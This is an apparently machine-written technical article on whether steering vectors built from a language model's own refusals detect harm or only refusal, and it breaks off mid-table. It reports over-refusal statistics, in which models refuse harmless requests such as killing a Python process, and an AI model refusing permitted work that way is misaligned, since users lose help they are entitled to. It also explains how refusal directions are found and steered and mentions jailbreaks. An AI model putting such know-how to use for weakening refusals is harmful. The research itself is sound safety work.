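# Circularity in Steering Vectors Derived from a Model's Own Refusals

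## Steering vectors, refusal and the question of circularity

A steering vector is a direction in a large language model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Researchers usually find one by running two groups of prompts through the model and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Adding the vector to the model's activations changes its behaviour. Measuring how far an activation points along the vector gives a score for whatever set the two groups apart. One much-studied case is refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

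Before computing the vector, someone has to sort the prompts, and an easy way is to give each one to the model and see whether it refuses. A vector based on this sorting may track how harmful requests are, or it may track only that particular model's refusing habits. In the second case, calling it a detector of harm is circular, because the vector is built from the model's refusals and detects only its tendency to refuse.

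Programmers ask "How can I kill a Python process?" when a program has frozen. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of safe requests with alarming vocabulary, contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse both. Anyone who labels requests as harmful because the model refused them will then group the Python question with questions about murder. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the vector is for.

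### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a second component transforms the list on its own, and the model adds both results to the list. The list at the start of a layer is called an activation, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write it as $x_i^{(l)}$ for token $i$ and layer $l$. One of their models, Llama-3 8B, has 32 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens yields 640 activations. The choice of token matters because attention uses only earlier tokens. In the example, the activation at "kill" cannot reflect the word "Python", which comes later.

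The last tokens of a prompt come from the chat template rather than the user. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models only continue a sequence of tokens, and that a conversation is one way of formatting that sequence. The template wraps each message in control tokens that mark the speaker, and often ends with a few tokens that signal the start of the reply. Without them, the model may continue the user's message. In the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* documents, an end-of-turn marker follows the user's question, then a header names the assistant as the next speaker.

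These closing tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between their activations on the Python question and on a request for a bomb must come from what the model has carried forward from the earlier text. Arditi and colleagues looked for their vectors only at these positions, and in nine of their thirteen models the best vector came from the last token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong safety signals at the assistant header in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. The template also seems to matter for the act of refusing, since a model may stop refusing the same prompt when the marker after the instruction is removed. That observation was one motivation for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own refusal.

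### Building a vector and using it

Call the two groups of prompts $A$ and $B$, and let $x(p)$ be the activation for prompt $p$ at one chosen layer and token. The difference of means is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p).$$

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from safety datasets for $A$ and 128 everyday instructions for $B$. They computed one candidate vector for each layer and each closing token, and kept the candidate that best changed refusal on a separate set of prompts. Some other methods start from a single pair of prompts or extract the main axis of variation from many pairs, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) chooses the difference of means as simpler and well supported. Harm and refusal enter through the choice of $A$ and $B$, since the formula refers to neither, and the vector includes every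 feature on which the two averages differ.

To steer a model, a researcher replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, in the notation of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). Arditi and colleagues tried this on Gemma 7B with a request for three health benefits of yoga. The steered model declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusals often mention danger, so a vector that only triggered a refusal could produce the same sentence, and the reply doesn't prove that the vector represents the idea of harm.

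The other use is reading. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $\hat{v}$, and the dot product

$$s(x) = \hat{v} \cdot x$$

is the projection score, which is high when an activation lies towards group $A$. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) puts one direction to both uses: its score shows whether harmfulness is readable from the activations, and adding or removing it shows whether refusal changes. The two results can differ, since a model may carry information that plays no part in its reply. A score also needs an interpretation from somewhere. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this a condition: a projection means something only if the vector accurately approximates the representation of the behaviour in question and that representation is roughly linear.

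### Harmfulness and refusal

People dispute whether some borderline requests are harmful, but a request's harmfulness does not depend on which model receives it, whereas refusal varies a great deal by model and occasion. Among 2023 models tested on the 250 safe prompts of Röttger and colleagues, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38%, while an early Mistral model without a system prompt fully refused 0.8%. The later models in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) and *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) both answer the Python question used as the running example. In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, the model's written reasoning opens with a remark about handling the question safely before giving the usual commands, so the word "kill" seems to affect the reasoning even when the reply is perfectly helpful.

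Crossing the property with the act gives four cells.

| | The model refuses | The model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Refused harmful: "How do I kill a person?" meets an apology | Accepted harmful: the same question gets instructions |
| **Harmless request** | Refused harmless: the Python question meets an apology | Accepted harmless: the Python question gets a command to type |

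Harmfulness and refusal agree in the top left and bottom right cells. The other two cells contain the disagreement prompts, which are either harmful but accepted or harmless but refused. Only these prompts can be used to distinguish the two properties, but researchers often leave them out. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), for instance, picks the layer for its harmful-refusal vector by the gap between refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts. When activations from these refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts form two clusters, Zhao and colleagues ask in their slides whether harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two separates them.

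Research on lie detection has met the same problem. A researcher instructs a model to be honest on half the trials and deceptive on the other half, then trains a classifier on its activations. If the model lies exactly when told to, then "was told to lie" and "lied" are the same label on every example, and no analysis of those data can say which of them the classifier learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and gives a formula for how closely the labels agree. The formula carries over to refusal. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and refusal rates $r_{\text{harmful}}$ and $r_{\text{harmless}}$, the labels "harmful" and "refused" agree on a share

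$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,r_{\text{harmful}} + (1 - r_{\text{harmless}})\,\right]$$

of the prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful prompts and 5% of 500 harmless ones. The labels then agree on 95% of the thousand, and only fifty prompts bear on the question of what the vector means. A better-behaved model leaves fewer still.

### Three claims about one vector

Suppose a model refuses the Python question, and a researcher puts that question in group $A$ with everything else the model refused. Each prompt's label is then a self-label, meaning that it comes from the model's own behaviour.

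Self-labels are the right labels for the claim that a vector controls refusal, because they record whether the model refused, and an annotator can't correct that. Moving the Python question to the other group because it is harmless would make the data worse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds such a vector from harmful prompts alone, subtracting the mean for those the model answered from the mean for those it refused. It is still an open question how much the word "refusal" covers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that steering along eleven different refusal directions changes the kind of refusal that results.

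"This vector detects harm" is a different claim, and the self-label on the Python question is wrong as a label for harm. The argument needs the premise that whatever this model refuses is harmful, which is the point at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* explains that begging the question can take the form of covertly treating an open question as settled. It classes this as an epistemic fault more than a logical one, which fits this case. A model that refuses sensibly could yield a vector that detects harm quite well, but the self-labels give no independent reason to believe that this vector does. For that, the researcher needs external labels from human annotators or a written policy.

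A more ambitious claim is that the vector captures what the model understands as harm. Human labels do not settle this claim either, because it concerns the model's own representation, which may differ from what annotators think. Self-labels do come from the model, but they beg the question by assuming that it refuses exactly those requests that it represents as harmful. A model that refuses the Python question may represent the request as dangerous, or it may represent it as harmless and refuse because of the wording. The refusal looks the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues report that what a model refuses does differ from what it represents as harmful, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds the corresponding directions nearly at right angles in GPT-OSS.

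Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often go beyond the modest claim and treat the refusal direction as a stand-in for harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues were more careful, calling their term a functional description and allowing that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) argues that anyone who says a model "encodes" a concept should state what level of evidence supports it. A classifier that perfectly separates two groups of prompts is weak evidence, since in that work a classifier separating food from technology reached the same 100% accuracy as one for politically sensitive topics.

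### Three forms of circularity

The mildest form is circular definition, in which "harmful" comes to mean "refused by this model". A vector that separates refused from accepted prompts then detects harm by definition. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, becomes impossible, because any request the model refuses, including the Python question, counts as harmful. A similar argument arose in physics, where Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it, a view known as operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists among the problems with this view that it made measuring procedures automatically reliable.

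NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, compares thermometers filled with different liquids. Where mercury reads 50 degrees, alcohol reads 44 and water 26. If each liquid defines its own temperature, none of them can be wrong. In the same way, if each model's refusals define harm, two models that disagree about the Python question would each be right in its own sense. Defining harm this way does little damage as long as the researcher keeps saying "refused by Llama 2", but it misleads once the researcher states the conclusion in terms of "harm".

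Testing is circular when a researcher builds a vector from a model's refusals, scores it against refusals by the same model, and reports the result as accuracy on harmfulness. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a vector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The vector gives the Python question a high score, and the question is labeled "harmful" because the model refused it, so the test counts a success. New prompts labeled by the same rule do not fix this. They show that the vector predicts refusal on new requests, which is useful to know but is different from showing that it detects harmfulness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a label that an item inherits from the way it was produced can be correct and still useless for validation.

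The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* shows how badly circularity can distort a score. It compared how nine models ranked 100 harmful requests along a direction derived from phrases of refusal and compliance. An early version of the score was self-referential and came out at a perfect 1.0 even for random vectors. The author caught the error and instead compared each model with the consensus of the other eight, which gave an average of 0.963. This score measured how much the models agreed but left open what they agreed about. Further tests suggested that the direction mostly tracked grammar, separating commands from statements. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* avoids circularity by using benchmark labels, which do not depend on its judge of refusals, to score how well harmfulness can be read from activations. A vector derived from refusals can be tested in the same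 way, so it can be evaluated soundly even if its origin is doubtful.

In a feedback loop, the vector's output becomes the next round's labels. Suppose the refused Python question and others like it tilt the first vector towards violent vocabulary. The researcher uses the vector to label a large new set of prompts, and "How do I kill time at the airport?" scores high and is labelled harmful. The researcher then uses that set to compute the next vector or train the next model. The model under study might have answered the airport question, but its refusals of other questions have caused this one to be mislabelled, and a test against the new labels would count the error as correct.

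## What a model's refusals record

Labelling prompts by a model's refusals turns the model into a measuring instrument for harmfulness, with "harmful" as the reading whenever it refuses. Its errors are the disagreement prompts, so its accuracy depends on the refusal rates for harmful and for harmless requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, combine them in a statistic known as Youden's J, which in the notation used above is

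$$J = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

J is 1 when refusal separates the two groups perfectly and 0 when it carries no information about them. In terms of J, the earlier formula for how often the labels "harmful" and "refused" agree simplifies to $(1+J)/2$.

Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that kept the task the same and changed only the protein, from an ordinary human one to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests and 3.0% of the benign ones, so in an even mixture of the two, whether it refused would match whether the request was risky 89% of the time. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% and 91.5%, which lowers the match to 52%, close to chance. This comparison is slightly unfair to Kimi, because even the riskiest requests had a legitimate research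 purpose and refusing them was not clearly correct. That ambiguity does not apply to the benign requests, and refusal rates on those ranged from 0% to 91.5% across the models.

### Over-refusal and acceptance

In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks through six models. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused in its own words on four of those benchmarks. The Python question comes from XSTest. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder collections of harmless requests that look dangerous, and HarmBench consists of harmful requests.

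| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

These models now refuse almost none of the harmless XSTest prompts, of which Llama 2 once refused 38%, but they still refuse harmless prompts from newer collections. The accuracy of the self-labels therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose a researcher mixes HarmBench with an equal number of harmless prompts and labels whatever Haiku 4.5 refuses as harmful. The harmful share of the refused group is $r_{\text{harmful}}/(r_{\text{harmful}} + r_{\text{harmless}})$, where $r$ is the refusal rate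 on each type of prompt. This share is 98% if the harmless prompts are from XSTest and 69% if they are from FalseReject, so in the second case nearly a third of the prompts labeled harmful are harmless.

Opus 5 looks lenient on HarmBench because the table leaves out Anthropic's filter, which stopped another 34.6% of those prompts before or during the reply. Across all 7,664 prompts, the filter blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790. Someone who collected labels through Anthropic's service without separating the two would attribute hundreds of the filter's blocks to the model, whose activations could not explain them.

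*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between how often models refuse harmless prompts and how often they comply with harmful ones, across 21 models with downloadable weights ($r = -0.032$). A model that refuses too much therefore does not reliably accept fewer harmful requests. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost no harmless prompts and produced unsafe content for 29.7% of toxic ones. The correlation deserves some caution because the two judge models agreed poorly about harmful compliance, and noisy measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. However, Airavata's combination of errors is too large for such noise to explain.

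### What else makes a model refuse

Alarming words are the best-known cause. When Al Hasan and Biswas asked Llama 2 the Python question, it declined to help "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". Words for social groups can have the same effect. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B responded by refusing to say anything discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all benign prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

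Refusals also depend on the kind of answer the user wants. Jordan took 265 prompts that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, all from outside the harmful benchmarks. Each asked for something usable, such as a procedure or a script. Jordan rewrote each one as a request to explain the same topic, and the refusals disappeared in 263 cases. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because an explanation is often less dangerous than a procedure, but it also affects requests with no evident danger. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of ordinary human proteins and every request to make one more stable, although only three prompts covered the second task.

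A model may also decline because it can't do what the user asks or doesn't know the answer. Weidener and colleagues use separate codes for inability and missing information, and they cite work by von Recum and colleagues that separates "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals. Jordan wrote sixty questions that asked for a negative judgment about some class of institution, such as which one was least accountable when things went wrong. Opus 5 often refused them. Two AI coders, working independently, agreed for 53 of the sixty that the reason was lack of knowledge (the model would be guessing), and for none that the request was wrong in itself. A rule that equates refusal with harm would put all sixty in the same category as requests for weapons.

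Some refusals follow a developer's rules. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) sorted 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and judged 296 clearly harmful, 29 dual-use, 33 a matter of policy only and 32 not harmful. Almost a quarter of the requests are therefore poor examples of harm, even though a model that refused all of them might look very safe. Some rules are political. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Pan and Xu in which models from China refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese far more often than models from elsewhere. Such refusals may reflect where a company operates much more than whether an answer would hurt anyone. In biology, Weidener and colleagues detected no difference between American and Asian models, but their test was too weak to rule out a moderate one.

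A yes-or-no label merges all these kinds of refusal, which may have separate directions, before any vector exists.

### How researchers detect a refusal

The oldest method searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It is quick and anyone can repeat it, but its errors depend on the model's style. Across all of Jordan's prompts, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judge models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching put Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, below the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally. As a result, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse nearly five times as often as Opus 5, when the judges found it refused less than twice as often. The method does better where refusals are formulaic. Weidener and colleagues searched the first 600 characters of 150 replies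 for strong refusal phrases and matched their panel of judges on 97.3%. All four mismatches were hedged refusals that the search missed.

A second method needs no reply at all. After reading a prompt $p$, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the researcher adds up the probabilities of a set $R$ of tokens that tend to open refusals, such as "I" in "I cannot":

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(p) = \sum_{t \in R} P(t \mid p).$$

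Measuring refusal from the first token takes little compute and gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. It assumes that the first token settles what follows, and sometimes it doesn't. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the opening of each reply from Olmo-3-7B, a base model, meaning one without chat training, and let the model continue. When the reply began with a space and "Okay", the model refused 38% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. When a full stop and a paragraph break came before the same word, it refused 82%. Asked how to commit a massacre, the model followed the second opening by restating the request, calling it serious and illegal, and refusing. Forced openings on a base model are an unusual setting, and two Qwen base models did not show the same benefit from the paragraph break. However, GPT-5 mini has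 produced the opposite failure in ordinary use, a reply that starts as a refusal and then answers the request.

The third method gives the whole reply to another language model, the judge, and asks for a label. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges from different companies and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. On over-refusal the judges reached 0.847, which is high. On harmful compliance their estimates for the various models correlated at only 0.356, and one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate at 0.11% where the other put it at 1.12%. They differed most over replies that mixed help with disclaimers. The correction for chance matters when one label dominates. Two judges in Larsen (2025), *The Instability of Safety*, gave the same label to 89.1% of replies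 to harmful prompts, but kappa was only 0.62. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

Human readers don't provide a perfect standard either. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors labelled 1,200 replies separately and reached a kappa of 0.65 on refusal. The paper compares this with the 0.72 reached, on a version of kappa for several raters, by the three annotators behind WildGuard, a model that many researchers use as a judge. People agree on flat apologies but have more trouble with replies that lecture, change the subject or help with half of the request. A judge that matches one annotator perfectly on such replies must disagree with another.

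All three methods are often used to sort replies into refused and complied, but some replies do neither. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave the base model unsafe prompts without fixing the opening of its reply, WildGuard judged only 62% of the non-refusing replies harmful. That figure overstates compliance, because the harmful label also covered replies that only began to comply or repeated the request. With one of the fixed openings, the model answered the Python question by saying it was trying to kill a Python process and asking how, which neither refuses nor helps. Wang, Zou and Wu use stricter rules. They count usable help as compliance even if it comes with a warning, and they count a repetitive or unclear reply as neither outcome. Without a rule like the second, the "accepted" group includes everything that isn't a refusal, even nonsense.

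### How far refusals vary

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge labelled each response "refuse", "partial" or "comply", and between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label across five seeds. Larsen attributes these changes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to the judge, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5.

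Jordan took every harmless prompt that a model had refused once and gave it to that model four more times. Most refusals held, and the share of prompts that now drew a mixture of refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These shares depend heavily on how one handles disagreements between the judges, and under the loosest rule they rise to between 22% and 35%. Jordan treats them as order-of-magnitude estimates and advises against using them to rank the models.

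The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, can affect refusals far more than the random seed does. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their biology requests under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three. The Claude models' rates may have been steadier partly because of filtering outside the model, which a system prompt would not affect. For the other three, a refusal rate means little without the system prompt used, and a self-label collected under one prompt may be wrong under another.

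Training also changes which requests a model refuses. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign protein requests and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%, although both refused every request in the riskiest group. A researcher who relabelled the same prompts with the newer model would therefore label many more of the benign protein requests "harmful". Chang and colleagues also report that a model's pattern of refusals across prompts identifies its pretraining run, the first and longest stage of its training. The harmfulness of the prompts could not identify the run, because it is the same for every model.

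### Random and systematic errors

Some of these errors would come out differently on another try. If a model answers the Python question nine times in ten and the researcher happens to record the tenth reply, the label is wrong by bad luck. Sampling, hardware rounding and an inconsistent judge all produce random errors of this kind, and repetition reduces them. When a model refuses a prompt with probability $q$, the refusal rate over $n$ independent tries has a standard error of

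$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

so ten tries cut the uncertainty to less than a third of what one try leaves. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority label 92.5% of the time when the temperatures varied, and that ten replies raised this above 97%.

If a model refuses the Python question every time because of the word "kill", asking it ten times only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong label. Errors from identity words, content policies, political restrictions and lack of knowledge are systematic because they recur whenever the feature of the request or model that causes them is present. Detection methods can also make systematic errors. A list of phrases will keep counting GPT-5 mini's polite preambles as refusals however many replies it scans. Finding systematic errors requires a source of labels that doesn't share them. In a steering vector, random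 errors mostly weaken the contrast between the two groups, while systematic errors add a different contrast.

The two kinds can be hard to separate, because replies vary by chance more on some topics than on others. Larsen scored each prompt by the share of its twenty replies that carried the most common label. Requests for copyrighted text averaged 0.57 and requests about self-harm averaged 0.99, though there were only fifteen self-harm requests and topics were assigned by simple keyword matching. The majority label therefore means very little for many of the copyright requests. A researcher who drops every unstable prompt would remove most of the copyright requests and keep all of those about self-harm. The remaining labels would be more repeatable, but the "harmful" group would cover a different range of subjects.

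## Where a model's own refusals enter the making of a vector

A model's refusals can shape a vector even when researchers don't use them to sort prompts into groups. Researchers may still drop prompts on which the model behaved unexpectedly, keep the layer and token whose vector changes refusal most, or count refusals to decide whether the vector works. A paper that truthfully describes its data as harmful and harmless prompts can therefore still depend on the model's behaviour at every later step.

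### The procedure of Arditi and colleagues

Several later methods build on the procedure that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, which labels prompts as harmful or harmless according to their source. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers compute vectors from 128 training prompts in each group and compare them on 32 validation prompts in each group. The model's behaviour plays no part at this stage, so the Python question would belong with the harmless prompts even if the model refused it.

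Behaviour enters when the researchers filter these prompts. Their released code runs each one through the model and converts the first-token probability $P_{\text{refuse}}$ into log odds,

$$\text{refusal score}(p) = \log\frac{P_{\text{refuse}}(p)}{1 - P_{\text{refuse}}(p)},$$

which are positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. By default, the code keeps a harmful prompt only if its score is positive and a harmless prompt only if its score is negative. It applies this rule to the training prompts as well as the validation prompts, so the figure of 128 gives the size of each training group before filtering. If the model tends to refuse the Python question, the question drops out of the harmless group. A bomb-making request that the model would answer drops out of the harmful one.

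For a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, the filter removes about 13 of the 256 training prompts. These are the prompts whose external labels disagree with the model's behaviour. Relabelling the remaining prompts by that behaviour would change neither group, so the external labels are in effect self-labels, at least as far as the first token measures refusal. The filter suits a search for whatever controls refusal, because harmful prompts that the model answers would weaken the contrast between the two groups, but it doesn't suit a search for harmfulness.

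The filter removes many more prompts when the model is permissive. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested Hermes 2 Pro, which refused only 19% of the harmful prompts. At that rate, about 25 of the 128 harmful training prompts would pass the filter. They would probably be the most blatantly harmful ones, and the vector would reflect whatever makes Hermes refuse those.

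The next step is to choose a layer and a token. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and its template ends with five closing tokens, so there are 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues ranked the candidates by how strongly each one affected the refusal score on the harmful validation prompts. They also required a candidate to raise the score on harmless prompts when added, and they excluded candidates that disturbed the model's other predictions or came from the last fifth of the layers. A candidate that tracked harm perfectly but had little influence on the first token of the reply would not be chosen. This ranking is appropriate for finding a vector that controls refusal, but it also makes the chosen vector more likely to represent refusal than one picked at random from the 160.

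Finally, Arditi and colleagues measured success by counting replies that contained refusal phrases. For harmful prompts, they also used Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. The classifier brings in a standard from outside the model, but it judges only the replies, so it can confirm that the vector changed the model's behaviour but cannot show what the vector represents. The researchers write that the meaning of their directions "remains unclear", and this design cannot settle it.

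### Choosing a layer and token without refusal phrases

Some places in a text yield much better steering vectors than others. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the methods of building and adding vectors fixed and changed only which text and tokens they read activations from. They tested three models on four kinds of behaviour, including refusal. Vectors from the last token of a prompt, before any reply, succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over the tokens of a finished reply succeeded 20% of the time, even though those replies plainly contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

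If that holds for refusal, a search for the strongest effect will favour activations that prepare a refusal over those that only represent what the request says. This would help explain why the last token was selected in most of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. However, the averages cover all four kinds of behaviour, and refusal alone may follow a different pattern.

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tried to choose among candidate vectors without using the model's replies at all. They object that a reply's first token can mislead, as when the reply opens with "Here's why I cannot help". Their groups come from the same collections as those of Arditi and colleagues, with 180 training and 100 validation prompts each. The filter they describe removes only prompts that appear in more than one split. They compute one candidate for each pairing of a layer with one of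 five closing tokens.

Siu and colleagues then score each candidate by its effect on activations. Adding a good candidate to the activations for harmless prompts should make later activations resemble those for harmful prompts, and removing it from the activations for harmful prompts should have the reverse effect. They measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and they measure it only in the 10% of layers where the two groups differ most.

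This removes refusal phrases from the choice, but the standard is now the model's average activation on prompts that other people labelled harmful. Siu and colleagues call the result a refusal direction because they expect the model to refuse those prompts. That expectation reverses the assumption behind using self-labels as labels for harm, and it also fails on disagreement prompts.

One of their experiments comes close to separating the two properties. They gave six models a system prompt that made them refuse everything, so the models refused both groups of prompts. The chosen vectors worked about as well as usual when only the validation prompts included this instruction, but the results varied by model when the training prompts included it too. Adding the resulting vector to Llama-3.1-8B still made it refuse 95% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% when the training prompts were normal.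 For Qwen2.5-72B, the figure fell from 63% to 1%.

The Llama result shows that a vector can control refusal even when the model refused every prompt in both groups. Perhaps the vector represented harm, and later layers turned that representation into refusal. Or the activations may still have carried the model's usual inclination to refuse some prompts and answer others, which the system prompt overrode only in the reply. Siu and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, but the experiment is consistent with both. The Qwen result suggests that, in that model, the ordinary vector relied on a real difference in refusal, although the system prompt may have disturbed the activations in other ways.

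Siu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge replies to harmful requests, but they went back to searching replies for refusal phrases to report how often a vector induced refusal. A method can thus choose its vector without using refusal phrases and still depend on them to measure its results, which makes those results subject to the errors of phrase matching.

### Splitting harmful prompts by the model's reply

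*ALTSTEER* uses self-labels openly. Its researchers took 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and replies with safety labels. They split the harmful prompts by whether the unmodified model refused and read activations at the last token of the chat template. If $\mu$ is the mean activation of a group, the vector is

$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \mu_{\text{refused, harmful}} - \mu_{\text{accepted, harmful}}.$$

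Both groups of prompts are labeled "harmful", so the vector cannot be a simple contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but it may still reflect degrees of harm. BeaverTails labels each prompt together with a reply, so a mild question can be in an unsafe pair because the reply was bad. A model presumably answers mild questions more often than requests for weapons. The refused prompts would then be more harmful on average, and the vector would include some of that difference.

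*ALTSTEER* also uses self-labels as a filter. It builds a second vector, meant to add explanations and safe alternatives to a refusal, using only harmful prompts that the model had refused. The model answered each of these prompts under two system prompts, one asking for a bare refusal and the other for a refusal with a reason and an alternative, and the researchers subtracted the means. They then removed the part of this vector along $v_{\text{refusal}}$, because the difference between the two kinds of answer might still involve refusal even though both are refusals.

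To decide when to steer, *ALTSTEER* measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal vector at every layer, and steers if the average is above zero. Averaging avoids a search for the best layer. With Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the layer used for steering led the method to steer on almost every prompt, and only 39% of those prompts were harmful. Averaging over all layers raised this to 99%, but the method then missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts.

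The final scores come from a judge model, GPT-4o. Three people independently labelled 300 of the replies as refusals or not, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 99% of them. This is good evidence that the refusal counts are accurate, but it doesn't show whether the refused prompts were harmful.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, had already used the same contrast between refused and accepted harmful prompts, and called it the rejection direction. They paired it with a harmfulness direction that uses only prompts the model accepted:

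$$d_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{accepted, harmless}} - \mu_{\text{accepted, harmful}}.$$

With this sign, the vector points towards harmlessness, despite its name. Here the self-label determines which prompts enter the data, and the external label determines which group they join. The accepted Python question would be in one group, and a harmful request that the model failed to refuse would be in the other.

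*PatchBench* (2026), which compares the side effects of several steering methods, describes this contrast as isolating harmfulness while keeping compliance fixed. The model did comply with both groups of prompts, but the contrast does not isolate harmfulness. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench and the harmful ones from other collections, so the vector also includes differences in style between the collections. A more serious problem is that a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests, and it may have accepted these because it failed to detect the harm. A direction built from such cases could miss much of what the model represents about requests it clearly identifies as dangerous.

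Even so, the two directions behave differently. Zhao, Guo and colleagues measured where Llama-3.1-8B placed seven kinds of jailbreak (harmful requests disguised to get past refusals) and three sets of harmless prompts, all of which the model had accepted. The table gives average positions relative to the accepted harmful prompts that the researchers used to build the vectors.

| Prompts that the model accepted | Position on the rejection direction | Position on the harmfulness direction |
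|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of jailbreak | −74.8 to −26.4 | −25.6 to −12.8 |
| Three harmless sets | −51.0 to −40.7 | 6.0 to 18.4 |

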